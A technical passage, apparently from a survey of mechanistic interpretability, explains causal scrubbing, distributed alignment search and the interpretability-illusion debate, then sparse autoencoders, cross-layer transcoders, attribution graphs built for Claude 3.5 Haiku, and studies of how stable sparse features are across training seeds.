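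In the addition example, the base input (1, 2, 3) has S = 3. If h holds S and nothing else that matters, we can replace it with its value on any input whose first two numbers add up to 3, such as (0, 3, 8). We can replace the activations that hold c with their values on any input that ends in 3, such as (7, 1, 3). Activations with no role in the hypothesis can come from any input. After these replacements, the network should still output 6. If the replacements lower its performance across many trials, the hypothesis has left out something the network uses.

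Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* applies the test to a small language model that continues repeated sequences (the induction behaviour described earlier) and to a network that classifies strings of parentheses. In both cases, the researchers used the test to refine their account of how the network works.

A vague hypothesis passes this test more easily than a precise one. Suppose h really holds only the sum a + b, but we claim it holds a and b separately. We may then replace h only with values from inputs with the same a and b, and the output will not change. The claim that every activation in the network matters allows no replacements, so it always passes. A good score is therefore informative only if the hypothesis allows many replacements. Geiger (2025) treats causal scrubbing, DAS and activation patching as cases of one theory of causal abstraction, but the tests can still differ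 in which wrong hypotheses they reject.

### Patching through a dormant pathway

DAS selects a subspace only by what happens to the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a swap can therefore have the predicted effect even if the network does not normally use that subspace to pass on the information. For a subspace with a single direction v, a vector of length 1, the patched activation is

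h_new = h(base) + [ v · h(source) − v · h(base) ] v

Patching along v can change the answer only if the activations along v differ between the two inputs and moving along v affects the output. These two properties can come from unrelated directions. Activations can differ along a disconnected direction, which affects no later component. Moving along a dormant direction can affect the output, but activations along it are the same for both inputs. If v is the sum of these two directions, rescaled to length 1, the difference along the disconnected direction determines how far the patch moves the activation. Part of that movement is along the dormant direction, which can change the output.

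Makelov and colleagues give an example with three hidden units, in a network that simply outputs its input x.

| Hidden unit | Value on input x | Weight in the output | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 0 | Disconnected |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | Dormant |
| 3 | x | 1 | Carries the signal |

With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, patching unit 3 changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. Patching along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 instead changes the hidden activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output is also 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. But unit 3 still has its old value, and the change in output comes from unit 2, which is always 0 in normal use.

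They then looked for this effect in the IOI circuit, using DAS to find a single direction for the position signal that the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers. They searched in two places between those groups of heads: the layer 8 MLP neurons and the residual stream after layer 8. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations are disconnected. In the residual stream, they counted a direction as disconnected if it cannot affect the queries of the three name movers. The table shows how much each patch lowered the logit difference, where 100% means that the two names have equal logits.

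| What they patched | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Patching one direction in the MLP has a far larger effect than patching the entire MLP, but most of that effect disappears when the disconnected part is removed. The residual stream direction passes the same check. Patching it also made the model switch to the other name on 74.8% of prompts, compared with 4.2% for the MLP direction.

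Makelov and colleagues think it possible but unlikely that the MLP really contains two position signals that normally cancel out, partly because they could find such directions even after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. They expect most MLP blocks that lie between two communicating components to contain such a direction. They therefore recommend searching in the residual stream, through which all updates to a token position must pass, and checking which components write to the direction and read from it.

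The effect may also explain why Hase and colleagues, in the work described in the previous section, could edit facts in layers that did not seem to store them. Makelov and colleagues found that, in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, ROME's edits have nearly the same effect as an intervention on a single direction with a large disconnected part. Such an edit can create a new pathway in a layer whether or not the model stores the fact there.

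*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion". It argues that these directions reflect the network's geometry, and that the test for illusions would also reject good explanations. The paper applies the test to unit 3 of the toy network, which does carry the signal. Removing the part of this direction that has no effect on the output leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along that vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, so 80% of the effect is lost.

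That figure depends on leaving the shortened vector unscaled. If we rescale it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output reaches 5 again. The same happens with the illusory direction, because this network's output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer. Both directions therefore fail the test without rescaling and pass with it. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, because rotating the hidden layer can make the illusory direction take the role of unit 3. They argue that a similar rotation in a real transformer would have to mix MLP neurons with the residual stream, which would give a worse explanation.

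Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. They interpret an IIA of 4.2% as a failure to find anything in the MLP. The percentages in the table above can be high even when the model's answer never changes. For example, if the probabilities of two names move from 50.5% and 49.5% to 50.25% and 49.75%, the logit difference halves. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so a component that consistently shifts the logits halfway is significant. Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiments on facts, where DAS learned a new direction for each pair of facts and nobody tested it on other pairs. Such a direction may implement only the uninteresting algorithm "return the source's answer".

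Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI search and got nearly the same results, with an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. Requiring a high IIA on new prompts would therefore have ruled out the MLP direction without a test for illusions. The check on the disconnected part is still useful when a component carries only some of the signal, because such a component may have a low IIA even if the model uses it.

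They also found that no single head in layer 8 had an IIA above about 0% for the position signal. Even heads 6 and 10, the two S-inhibition heads in that layer, together reached less than 20%. A group of heads can therefore encode a variable that no single head in the group encodes.

### When the map can take any form

DAS uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any map that can be reversed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit on the map, the definition excludes almost nothing. Any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network, given five assumptions:

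- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The addition example shows why this is plausible. If the activations identify the input, a sufficiently complex map can recover a and b from them and add the two to get S, even if the network never adds a to b. After the swap, the map can convert the new value of S back into activations that make the network output 12.

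The proof shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether they could learn one. They replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network. On the task with two pairs of objects, rotations had worked much worse in the third layer than in the first, but these more powerful maps brought the IIA close to perfect in all three layers. The IIA exceeded 80% even in a network with random weights. Geiger and colleagues had seen a milder form of this effect with rotations, which could raise the IIA of an untrained network only when its hidden layer was much larger than its input.

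Sutter and colleagues then tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on IOI. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same order in both halves of the sentence. With the non-linear maps, untrained models of every size reached an IIA of 100%. The theorem does not cover these models, because they cannot do the task. With rotations, the largest model's IIA rose roughly in step with its ability to do the task, and approached 100% only once the model was fully trained. But rotations are not a complete safeguard, because the IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy.

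The non-linear maps worked on new prompts with familiar names, but the IIA was low when the training and test prompts used different names. By contrast, Makelov and colleagues tested their direction in the residual stream with new names, objects, places and sentence templates, and it still switched the answer on about three quarters of the prompts. Testing on unfamiliar material therefore seems to catch at least some maps that perform the computation themselves. Sutter and colleagues agree that generalisation should matter, but they see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. Research on probes faced the same problem, because a powerful probe can learn a task that the network never performs.

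Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem and compare it to an older philosophical argument by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system carries out almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues keep the loose definition, because we can use even a strange map to work out how to control the network in terms of the algorithm. But they hold that a network can implement an algorithm in this sense without the algorithm explaining its behaviour.

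They illustrate the difference with a circuit for the task with two pairs. One part of the circuit computes whether the first pair matches. Another computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies that answer. No part computes whether the second pair matches, but we can define a variable that is true exactly when the two parts agree, and it will always correctly indicate whether the second pair matches. Under this map, the circuit implements the algorithm that compares each pair separately. But an experimenter has to rewire the circuit to set one of the algorithm's variables, and many people would say that the circuit does not really compare each pair separately.

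Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that a good explanation should predict what happens on untested inputs. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair, and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we would expect the child to solve it with arrows. A map fitted to particular inputs does not support such a prediction. They cite Huang and colleagues, who located variables with linear maps and used them to predict how models would behave on altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in a different currency.

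This gives a reason to prefer linear maps, but only if networks store their variables linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that requires a non-linear map. Sutter and colleagues think there is strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. Both papers cite small recurrent networks that learn a non-linear encoding when trained to repeat a sequence. In such a network, a search limited to rotations could miss an algorithm the network uses.

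## How are circuits built from sparse features?

The search methods described so far use the network's own components, such as heads and neurons, and DAS requires researchers to specify an algorithm before searching for a direction. Sparse-feature methods first learn a large set of directions from the network's activations on ordinary text, without targeting a particular behaviour. Researchers then look for circuits among these directions.

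### Why neurons seemed to be poor units

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, like the one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. When such a neuron is part of a circuit, it is hard to say what information it contributes. The leading explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction spread over many neurons and letting the directions overlap.

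Two neurons can represent three concepts if the concepts have directions 120 degrees apart, such as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first concept is present, the activation is (1, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so a later component that ignores negative values responds only to the first concept. If the first two concepts are present together, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. Only the two present concepts have positive dot products, but these are half as large as before. The arrangement therefore works best when few concepts are present at once. Neither neuron has a single meaning, because each one changes with at least two of the concepts.

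### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to recover such directions. Its encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature activations z, and its decoder rebuilds x from them:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = Σ_i z_i d_i + b_dec

ReLU sets negative values to zero, z_i is the activation of feature i, and d_i is that feature's direction. The dictionary has far more features than x has dimensions. Training minimises

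‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i |z_i|

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second, the sparsity penalty, adds to the loss for every active feature, so the SAE learns to keep most features at zero. The directions usually have a fixed length, since the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty just by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

The penalty also shrinks the features that should be active. If a feature's true strength is 3 and λ is 1, the SAE minimises (3 − z)² + z, which gives z = 2.5. The TopK rule avoids this by replacing the penalty with a rule that keeps the k largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero. Barez and colleagues report that researchers commonly choose a k between 32 and 150. Another variant, JumpReLU, gives each feature its own threshold and leaves any value above it unchanged.

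Researchers want features that match the concepts the network uses, and sparsity is only a proxy for this. Barez and colleagues describe a failure called absorption, in which a feature for words starting with "s" does not activate on "short" because a more specific feature for "short" already includes that information. A circuit with only the general feature would then seem not to apply to "short". The features an SAE finds also depend on the dictionary size and the random seed.

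### Patching features instead of neurons

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, searched for circuits among SAE features in Pythia-70M, a small language model. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream of every layer, then rewrote each activation as

x = Σ_i f_i(x) v_i + b + ε(x)

where f_i(x) is the activation of feature i, v_i is its direction, and ε(x) is whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. This error accounted for 1–15% of the variance. Because the formula includes ε(x), the right-hand side equals x exactly, and the rewriting does not change the model's output. Each feature and each error then becomes a node in the computation graph, which researchers can patch like any other component. Leaving out the errors would have meant studying a damaged model.

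The search resembles those described earlier. Marks and colleagues estimated each node's effect from gradients, averaged over ten points between the two activations, and kept the nodes whose effects were above a threshold. They did the same for edges.

On subject–verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Marks and colleagues point out that this comparison is not entirely fair, because one error node contains a whole vector and so can carry much more information than a neuron. Performance fell sharply when they removed the residual stream's error nodes. They also measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards, because earlier features tend to respond to particular words that may not occur in the test prompts.

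Raising the threshold made the circuit for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like" small enough to annotate by hand. Some of its features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote the matching verb forms. Others detect the start of a relative clause, and the circuit uses them to move the information about the subject to the end of the clause. The circuit has 86 nodes, but its faithfulness is only 0.21, so much of the behaviour depends on parts of the model outside it.

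### Removing an unwanted cue from a classifier

Marks and colleagues also tested whether feature circuits are useful for changing a model. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. On a balanced set of biographies, its answers matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and their gender 87.4% of the time.

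The classifier's circuit contained 67 features. The researchers looked at the texts that activated each one and judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, including features that promote words associated with women. They set these 55 to zero, a procedure they call SHIFT. The table compares the result with other ways of changing the classifier. The last column gives the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups, one of which is male nurses.

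| Classifier | Correct profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features removed, chosen using balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 features removed, chosen by hand (SHIFT) | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then more training on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
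| Trained on balanced data from the start | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data, without using any labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. The researchers could not try the same procedure with neurons, because they could interpret almost none of the neurons. SHIFT's result is better evidence for the features than plausible labels alone, since the classifier's behaviour changed as expected from the labels. But gender is an easy cue to recognise, and the people who judged the features had designed the test, so a cue that nobody suspected might be harder to spot.

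### Transcoders

SAE features describe the activations at one point in the network, but not how the next MLP block transforms them. The effect of an SAE feature on a later one passes through thousands of neurons, and it changes with the input because the neurons are non-linear. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) therefore trains a different kind of network. A transcoder reads the MLP block's input and predicts its output:

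z = ReLU(W_in h_in + b_in), h_out ≈ W_out z + b_out

The training loss again has a reconstruction term and a sparsity penalty. Researchers can then replace the MLP block with the transcoder. Each transcoder feature has an encoder direction, which determines what activates it, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the residual stream. The dot product of one feature's decoder direction with a later feature's encoder direction gives the strength of their connection through the stream, which is the same for every prompt.

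*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) adds a direct linear path from the MLP's input to the transcoder's output. The features of these "skip transcoders" were easier to interpret than those of SAEs that increased the language model's loss by the same amount.

With a separate transcoder in every layer, the same feature often appears many times, because several MLP blocks in a row may strengthen the same signal. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can represent the signal once. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted MLP output at layer ℓ is

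ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} a_k

where a_k holds the activations of the features that read at layer k, and W_dec^{k→ℓ} holds the directions they write at layer ℓ. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, compared the two designs on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With per-layer transcoders, the graph contained a chain of seven features that all represented Copenhagen. The CLT replaced the chain with features in layer 1.

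CLTs take a lot of compute to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million features would take about 210 hours on an H100 GPU for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, and training one with 5 million features would take about 3,800 hours for the 9-billion-parameter model.

### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues use CLTs to draw an attribution graph, which shows how features contribute to a model's answer to a single prompt. They build it in four steps.

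1. They replace every MLP block with the CLT's reconstruction. The attention heads stay as they are. This is the replacement model.
2. They adapt the replacement model to the prompt. They run the original model, save its attention patterns and the sizes σ used in normalisation, and hold both fixed. They also add an error term at each layer and token position, equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the reconstruction.
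3. They calculate the edges. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the most likely output tokens.
4. They prune the graph to the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.

After step 2, the adapted model has exactly the same activations and output as the original on this prompt. The construction guarantees this match however poor the CLT is, so the match is not evidence that the features are right. Ameisen and colleagues compare the adapted model to an approximation of a curve near one point, which can be exact at that point and wrong further away.

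Fixing the attention patterns and normalisation makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The weight of the edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s · Σ_ℓ d_{s,ℓ}ᵀ J_ℓ e_t

Here a_s is the source's activation, d_{s,ℓ} is the decoder direction it writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the target's encoder direction. The sum runs from the source's layer to the layer before the target's. The matrix J_ℓ accounts for the routes from source to target through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. If both features are at the same token position and no attention head or normalisation step lies between them, J_ℓ can be omitted. The weight is then the source's activation times the dot product of its summed decoder directions with the target's encoder direction.

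The edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold. Suppose a feature that promotes "Austin" receives input from a "Texas" feature with activation 4 and a connection of 0.5, and from a "capital" feature with activation 3 and a connection of 0.4. If an error node adds 0.3, the total is 2 + 1.2 + 0.3 = 3.5. The "Texas" feature then accounts for 2 of the 3.5. (These numbers are invented.)

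For pruning, the researchers take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence of each node on every other through paths of any length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that make up about 80% of the total influence on the output, then the edges that make up about 98% of the influence in the pruned graph. This typically removes nine in ten nodes. They call the thresholds arbitrary. On one acronym prompt, keeping 80% of the influence left 55 nodes, and keeping 95% left 236.

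Even a pruned graph can be hard to read, partly because many features have nearly the same role. Ameisen and colleagues gave Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku twelve prompts that it completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. They therefore group similar features by hand into "supernodes". In the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", for example, three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter matters for the acronym. Grouping takes judgement, so different researchers might draw different diagrams from the same graph.

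Several later methods automate this step. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) groups features by how they respond to additional prompts. *ADAG* (2026) groups them by their attributions and writes a description of each group. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) has a language model do the grouping and tests this on 15 graphs that people had already annotated. Its procedure ignores each feature's layer and token position and the edges between features, all of which human annotators can use.

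### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a CLT with 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might first identify the state as Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

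The graph contained both the two-step route and direct edges from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features. On the two-step route, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and features for the word "capital" activated features that promote the name of a capital. The "Texas" features and the capital-promoting features then both activated features that promote "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues tested the two-step route in the original model. They set each group of features to a negative multiple of its normal activation and measured the effect on the other groups and on the model's answer.

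- Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on the features that promote a capital. The model named the capitals of other states.
- Suppressing the features that promote a capital made the model give answers that were not capitals.
- Suppressing the "Texas" features and activating "California" features, taken from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", changed the answer to "Sacramento".

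The last test works like an interchange intervention because the two-step account predicts a specific new answer. It is strong evidence that the model uses information about the state to choose the capital, but it does not show how much the two-step route contributes in normal use compared with the direct route.

Other predictions failed in their details. For "36+59=", the graph showed one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2. The model answered 91. These results supported the separation into pathways better than they supported the account of what happens within each pathway.

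The method also revealed a step that is not visible in the model's output. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there could make it write a line ending in "habit". They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) has since used similar graphs, built from transcoders, to study when models plan this way.

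### How closely the graphs match the model

The most direct test is to run the replacement model without error terms or frozen attention. Ameisen and colleagues ran this test on an 18-layer research model, using a CLT with 10 million features. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. They chose tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text, which includes many easy tokens. Barez and colleagues note that the model was small and the prompts short, and that matching the top token doesn't show whether the rest of the distribution matches.

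The reconstruction error was about 11.5% for this small model and 21.7% for Haiku, whose CLT had three times as many features. On average, 88 features were active per token in the small model and 235 in Haiku.

Even a good reconstruction might come from a different mechanism, so Ameisen and colleagues also ablated features in the original model. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect measured by ablation. They then made the same small changes to the original model and the adapted replacement model. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so long chains in a graph are less reliable than single steps.

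Some of the intervention tests are easier to pass than they look. Because a CLT feature writes to many layers, researchers have to choose a range of layers in which to change it, and they hold the MLP outputs within that range constant. If the target feature reads from the stream inside this range, the direct effect must agree with the graph, so the informative results are the effects on later features and on the model's answer. In the case studies, Ameisen and colleagues usually chose the range that gave the largest effect, and often needed to push features well below zero to change the output. Lindsey and colleagues did at least settle their labels and groups before measuring the effects.

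Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published cases from that quarter, and say that even in these cases they describe only a small fraction of the mechanism.

### What the graphs leave out

Since the attention patterns are fixed, an attribution graph shows what information a head moves but not why the head attended to it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt". The graph shows "Sally" features promoting the answer "Sally", but not that induction heads find the earlier "Sally" because it follows "Aunt". When Haiku had to choose the year World War II ended from three options, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the question, but did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

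The IOI circuit would pose the same problem. Its S-inhibition heads change where the name movers attend, so a graph with frozen attention could show the name movers copying "Mary" but not why they did not copy "John". The intervention tests cannot reveal this omission, because Ameisen and colleagues keep the attention patterns fixed in those tests too.

Error nodes hide a different part of the computation, because they have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace stops when it reaches one. In one case, the user disguised a request for malware with odd spelling and capital letters, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the features behind the refusal. The CLT's training data probably contained little text like this. Such gaps are a particular problem for safety research, which often concerns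 unusual inputs.

Graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer a question, and features for well-known people suppress them. If the model wrongly answers a question about someone it knows little about, this may be because the "can't answer" features failed to activate. To find them, researchers have to compare the prompt with one that activates them.

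### When a graph skips a step

A CLT can also give a complete but wrong account. *Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* demonstrates this with a small network whose weights the researchers set by hand. The inputs a, b, c and d are each +1 or −1, and the network computes whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. It has two MLP layers:

- Layer 0 computes e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1) and h = ReLU(d − c − 1). If a and b differ, either e or f is 1. If c and d differ, either g or h is 1.
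- Layer 1 computes ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) trained on all 16 possible inputs reconstructed both layers perfectly, but none of its layer 1 features were ever active. Instead, four layer 0 features detected the four inputs for which the answer is true and wrote the answer directly to the output of layer 1. The CLT had replaced a two-step computation with a lookup table. Per-layer transcoders cannot take this shortcut, because their layer 0 features cannot write to the output of layer 1.

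The sparsity penalty favours the shortcut. The penalty for each active CLT feature depends on the combined length of all the directions the feature writes. Ignoring that the penalty levels off at high values, one feature that writes a direction of length 1 in each of two layers has a penalty of √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41, while two separate features that each write one such direction have a total penalty of 2.

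Evidence from real models is less direct, because nobody knows their true circuits. In GPT-2 small, the researchers' CLT often had more than three times as many active features in layer 0 as in later layers, whereas per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the contribution to the answer in CLT graphs came from layers 0 and 1, while with per-layer transcoders it built up steadily across the layers. But Ameisen and colleagues found that the two designs predicted the direction of a change's effects about equally well.

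A commenter on the original post argued that a skipped step matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on inputs other than +1 and −1. The researchers replied that a circuit should also describe how the model reaches its answer. That description matters most to someone who wants to know whether a model reasons through a problem or recalls the answer.

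In the Dallas case, a bias towards shortcuts gives no reason to doubt the "Texas" step, because such a bias would hide intermediate steps. The interventions also support that step. The direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin" are more doubtful. They may reflect a real shortcut in Haiku, but a CLT could also produce them by compressing the two steps into one.

### Extensions since 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released tools for building these graphs in open-weight models, and researchers from several organisations published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides software for training CLTs, and *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) changes how transcoders divide their active features among the layers. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge* (2026) traces the features that contribute to a probe's reading instead of an output token.

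*DifFRACT* (2026) extends attribution graphs to models that generate images. In the models it studied, the main influence shifted from text-processing features to image-processing ones as generation went on. The paper also used the graphs to choose which features to edit in order to change the colour a model tends to give an object. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, this worked more often than choosing features that were active together, but the edits still destroyed a third of the objects.

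*CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara et al., 2026) uses feature circuits to steer models. It connects SAE features in different layers if they are active on the same prompts and have similar directions, then pushes the model along these directions in several layers at once. It was the only one of nine methods to reduce the unwanted behaviour while keeping the text fluent in all eight combinations of model and dataset. But two features can be active together without one causing the other, and the paper describes its connections as approximations. As Wang and Veitch found with truthfulness, successful steering does not show that the model itself uses the chosen components in this way.

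Attribution graphs can be built without a learned dictionary. ADAG builds its graphs from MLP neurons, following *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which argues that small circuits of neurons can explain a model's behaviour. This removes the need to train a transcoder and avoids the reconstruction errors a transcoder would introduce.

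## Do sparse features depend on how the dictionary was trained?

A feature circuit can only contain features that are in the dictionary, so retraining the dictionary with a different random seed, size or limit on the number of active features may change the circuit.

### Matching two dictionaries

An SAE's features have no fixed order, so feature 12 in one dictionary has no connection with feature 12 in another. Researchers therefore pair features by the cosine similarity of their directions,

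cos(d, d′) = d · d′ / ( ‖d‖ ‖d′‖ )

which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular. In 512 dimensions, the absolute value of their cosine averages about 0.035.

The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose feature A1 has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to B1 and B2, and feature A2 has similarities of 0.85 and 0.1. Pairing A1 with its nearest neighbour, B1, leaves A2 with B2, for a total of 1.0. The algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 instead, for a total of 1.65.

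Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran this algorithm once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. Two SAEs with 32,768 features, trained on one MLP block of Pythia-160M with the same data in the same order, shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The fraction of features without a counterpart fell only slowly as more seeds were added. With nine SAEs on the Pythia block, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight.

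Dictionaries overlapped less between training runs when they were larger or, for TopK SAEs, when k was higher. Longer training increased the overlap. SAEs that use ReLU and a sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Some of the unshared features were still meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well, but it had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with the feature matched to it in the other dictionary. A clear label therefore does not indicate that another run would find the same feature.

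Very small dictionaries can be much more stable. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) retrained a 15-feature SAE five times and matched 93.3% of the features on average. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) report a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language model activations, given suitable design choices. Their measure averages the similarity of matched features instead of counting those above a threshold, so the 0.80 is not directly comparable with the 30%.

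### Why some features come back

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and k = 64. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of the features were stable and 10% unstable.

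Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random sets of features and put the SAE's reconstruction back into GPT-2. Switching off stable features harmed both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than switching off four times as many unstable ones. They chose that ratio because unstable features are active less often. Unstable features also tended to respond to the surface form of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

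Even so, the unstable features had some structure as a group. Together they occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and they spanned a similar space from seed to seed. Two SAEs can cover the same space with different directions. Suppose one SAE covers a plane with features at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another covers the same plane with features at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each feature is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine of 0.5, so none of them match.

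Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this instability with artificial activations built from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and the SAEs found them with almost every seed. The other twenty lay in one plane, and features from that plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the mechanism can produce instability, but not that it explains every unstable feature in GPT-2.

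Some of the instability may be left over from the features' random starting values. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their seed. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 recurred in the other run, and about 78% of these closely matched a single MLP neuron, both in what activated them and in what they wrote. With a million features, only 22,000 recurred, and just under half of those matched a neuron. In TopK transcoders, the encoder directions of the features that did not match a neuron had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their starting values, so many still pointed partly in their starting directions. In a JumpReLU transcoder, however, most of the features that were ever active had moved far from their starting values.

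### Predicting stability from one run

Training dozens of SAEs to find the stable features takes a lot of compute. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) asked whether a single run is enough to identify them. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on Pythia-70M, using three seeds for each value of k, and called a feature stable if it had a match in both other runs. The results below were measured after one billion training tokens.

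| k | Features that were active often enough to study | Stable share of all features |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97.3% | 64.2% |
| 128 | 89.4% | 55.7% |
| 256 | 21.4% | 3.4% |

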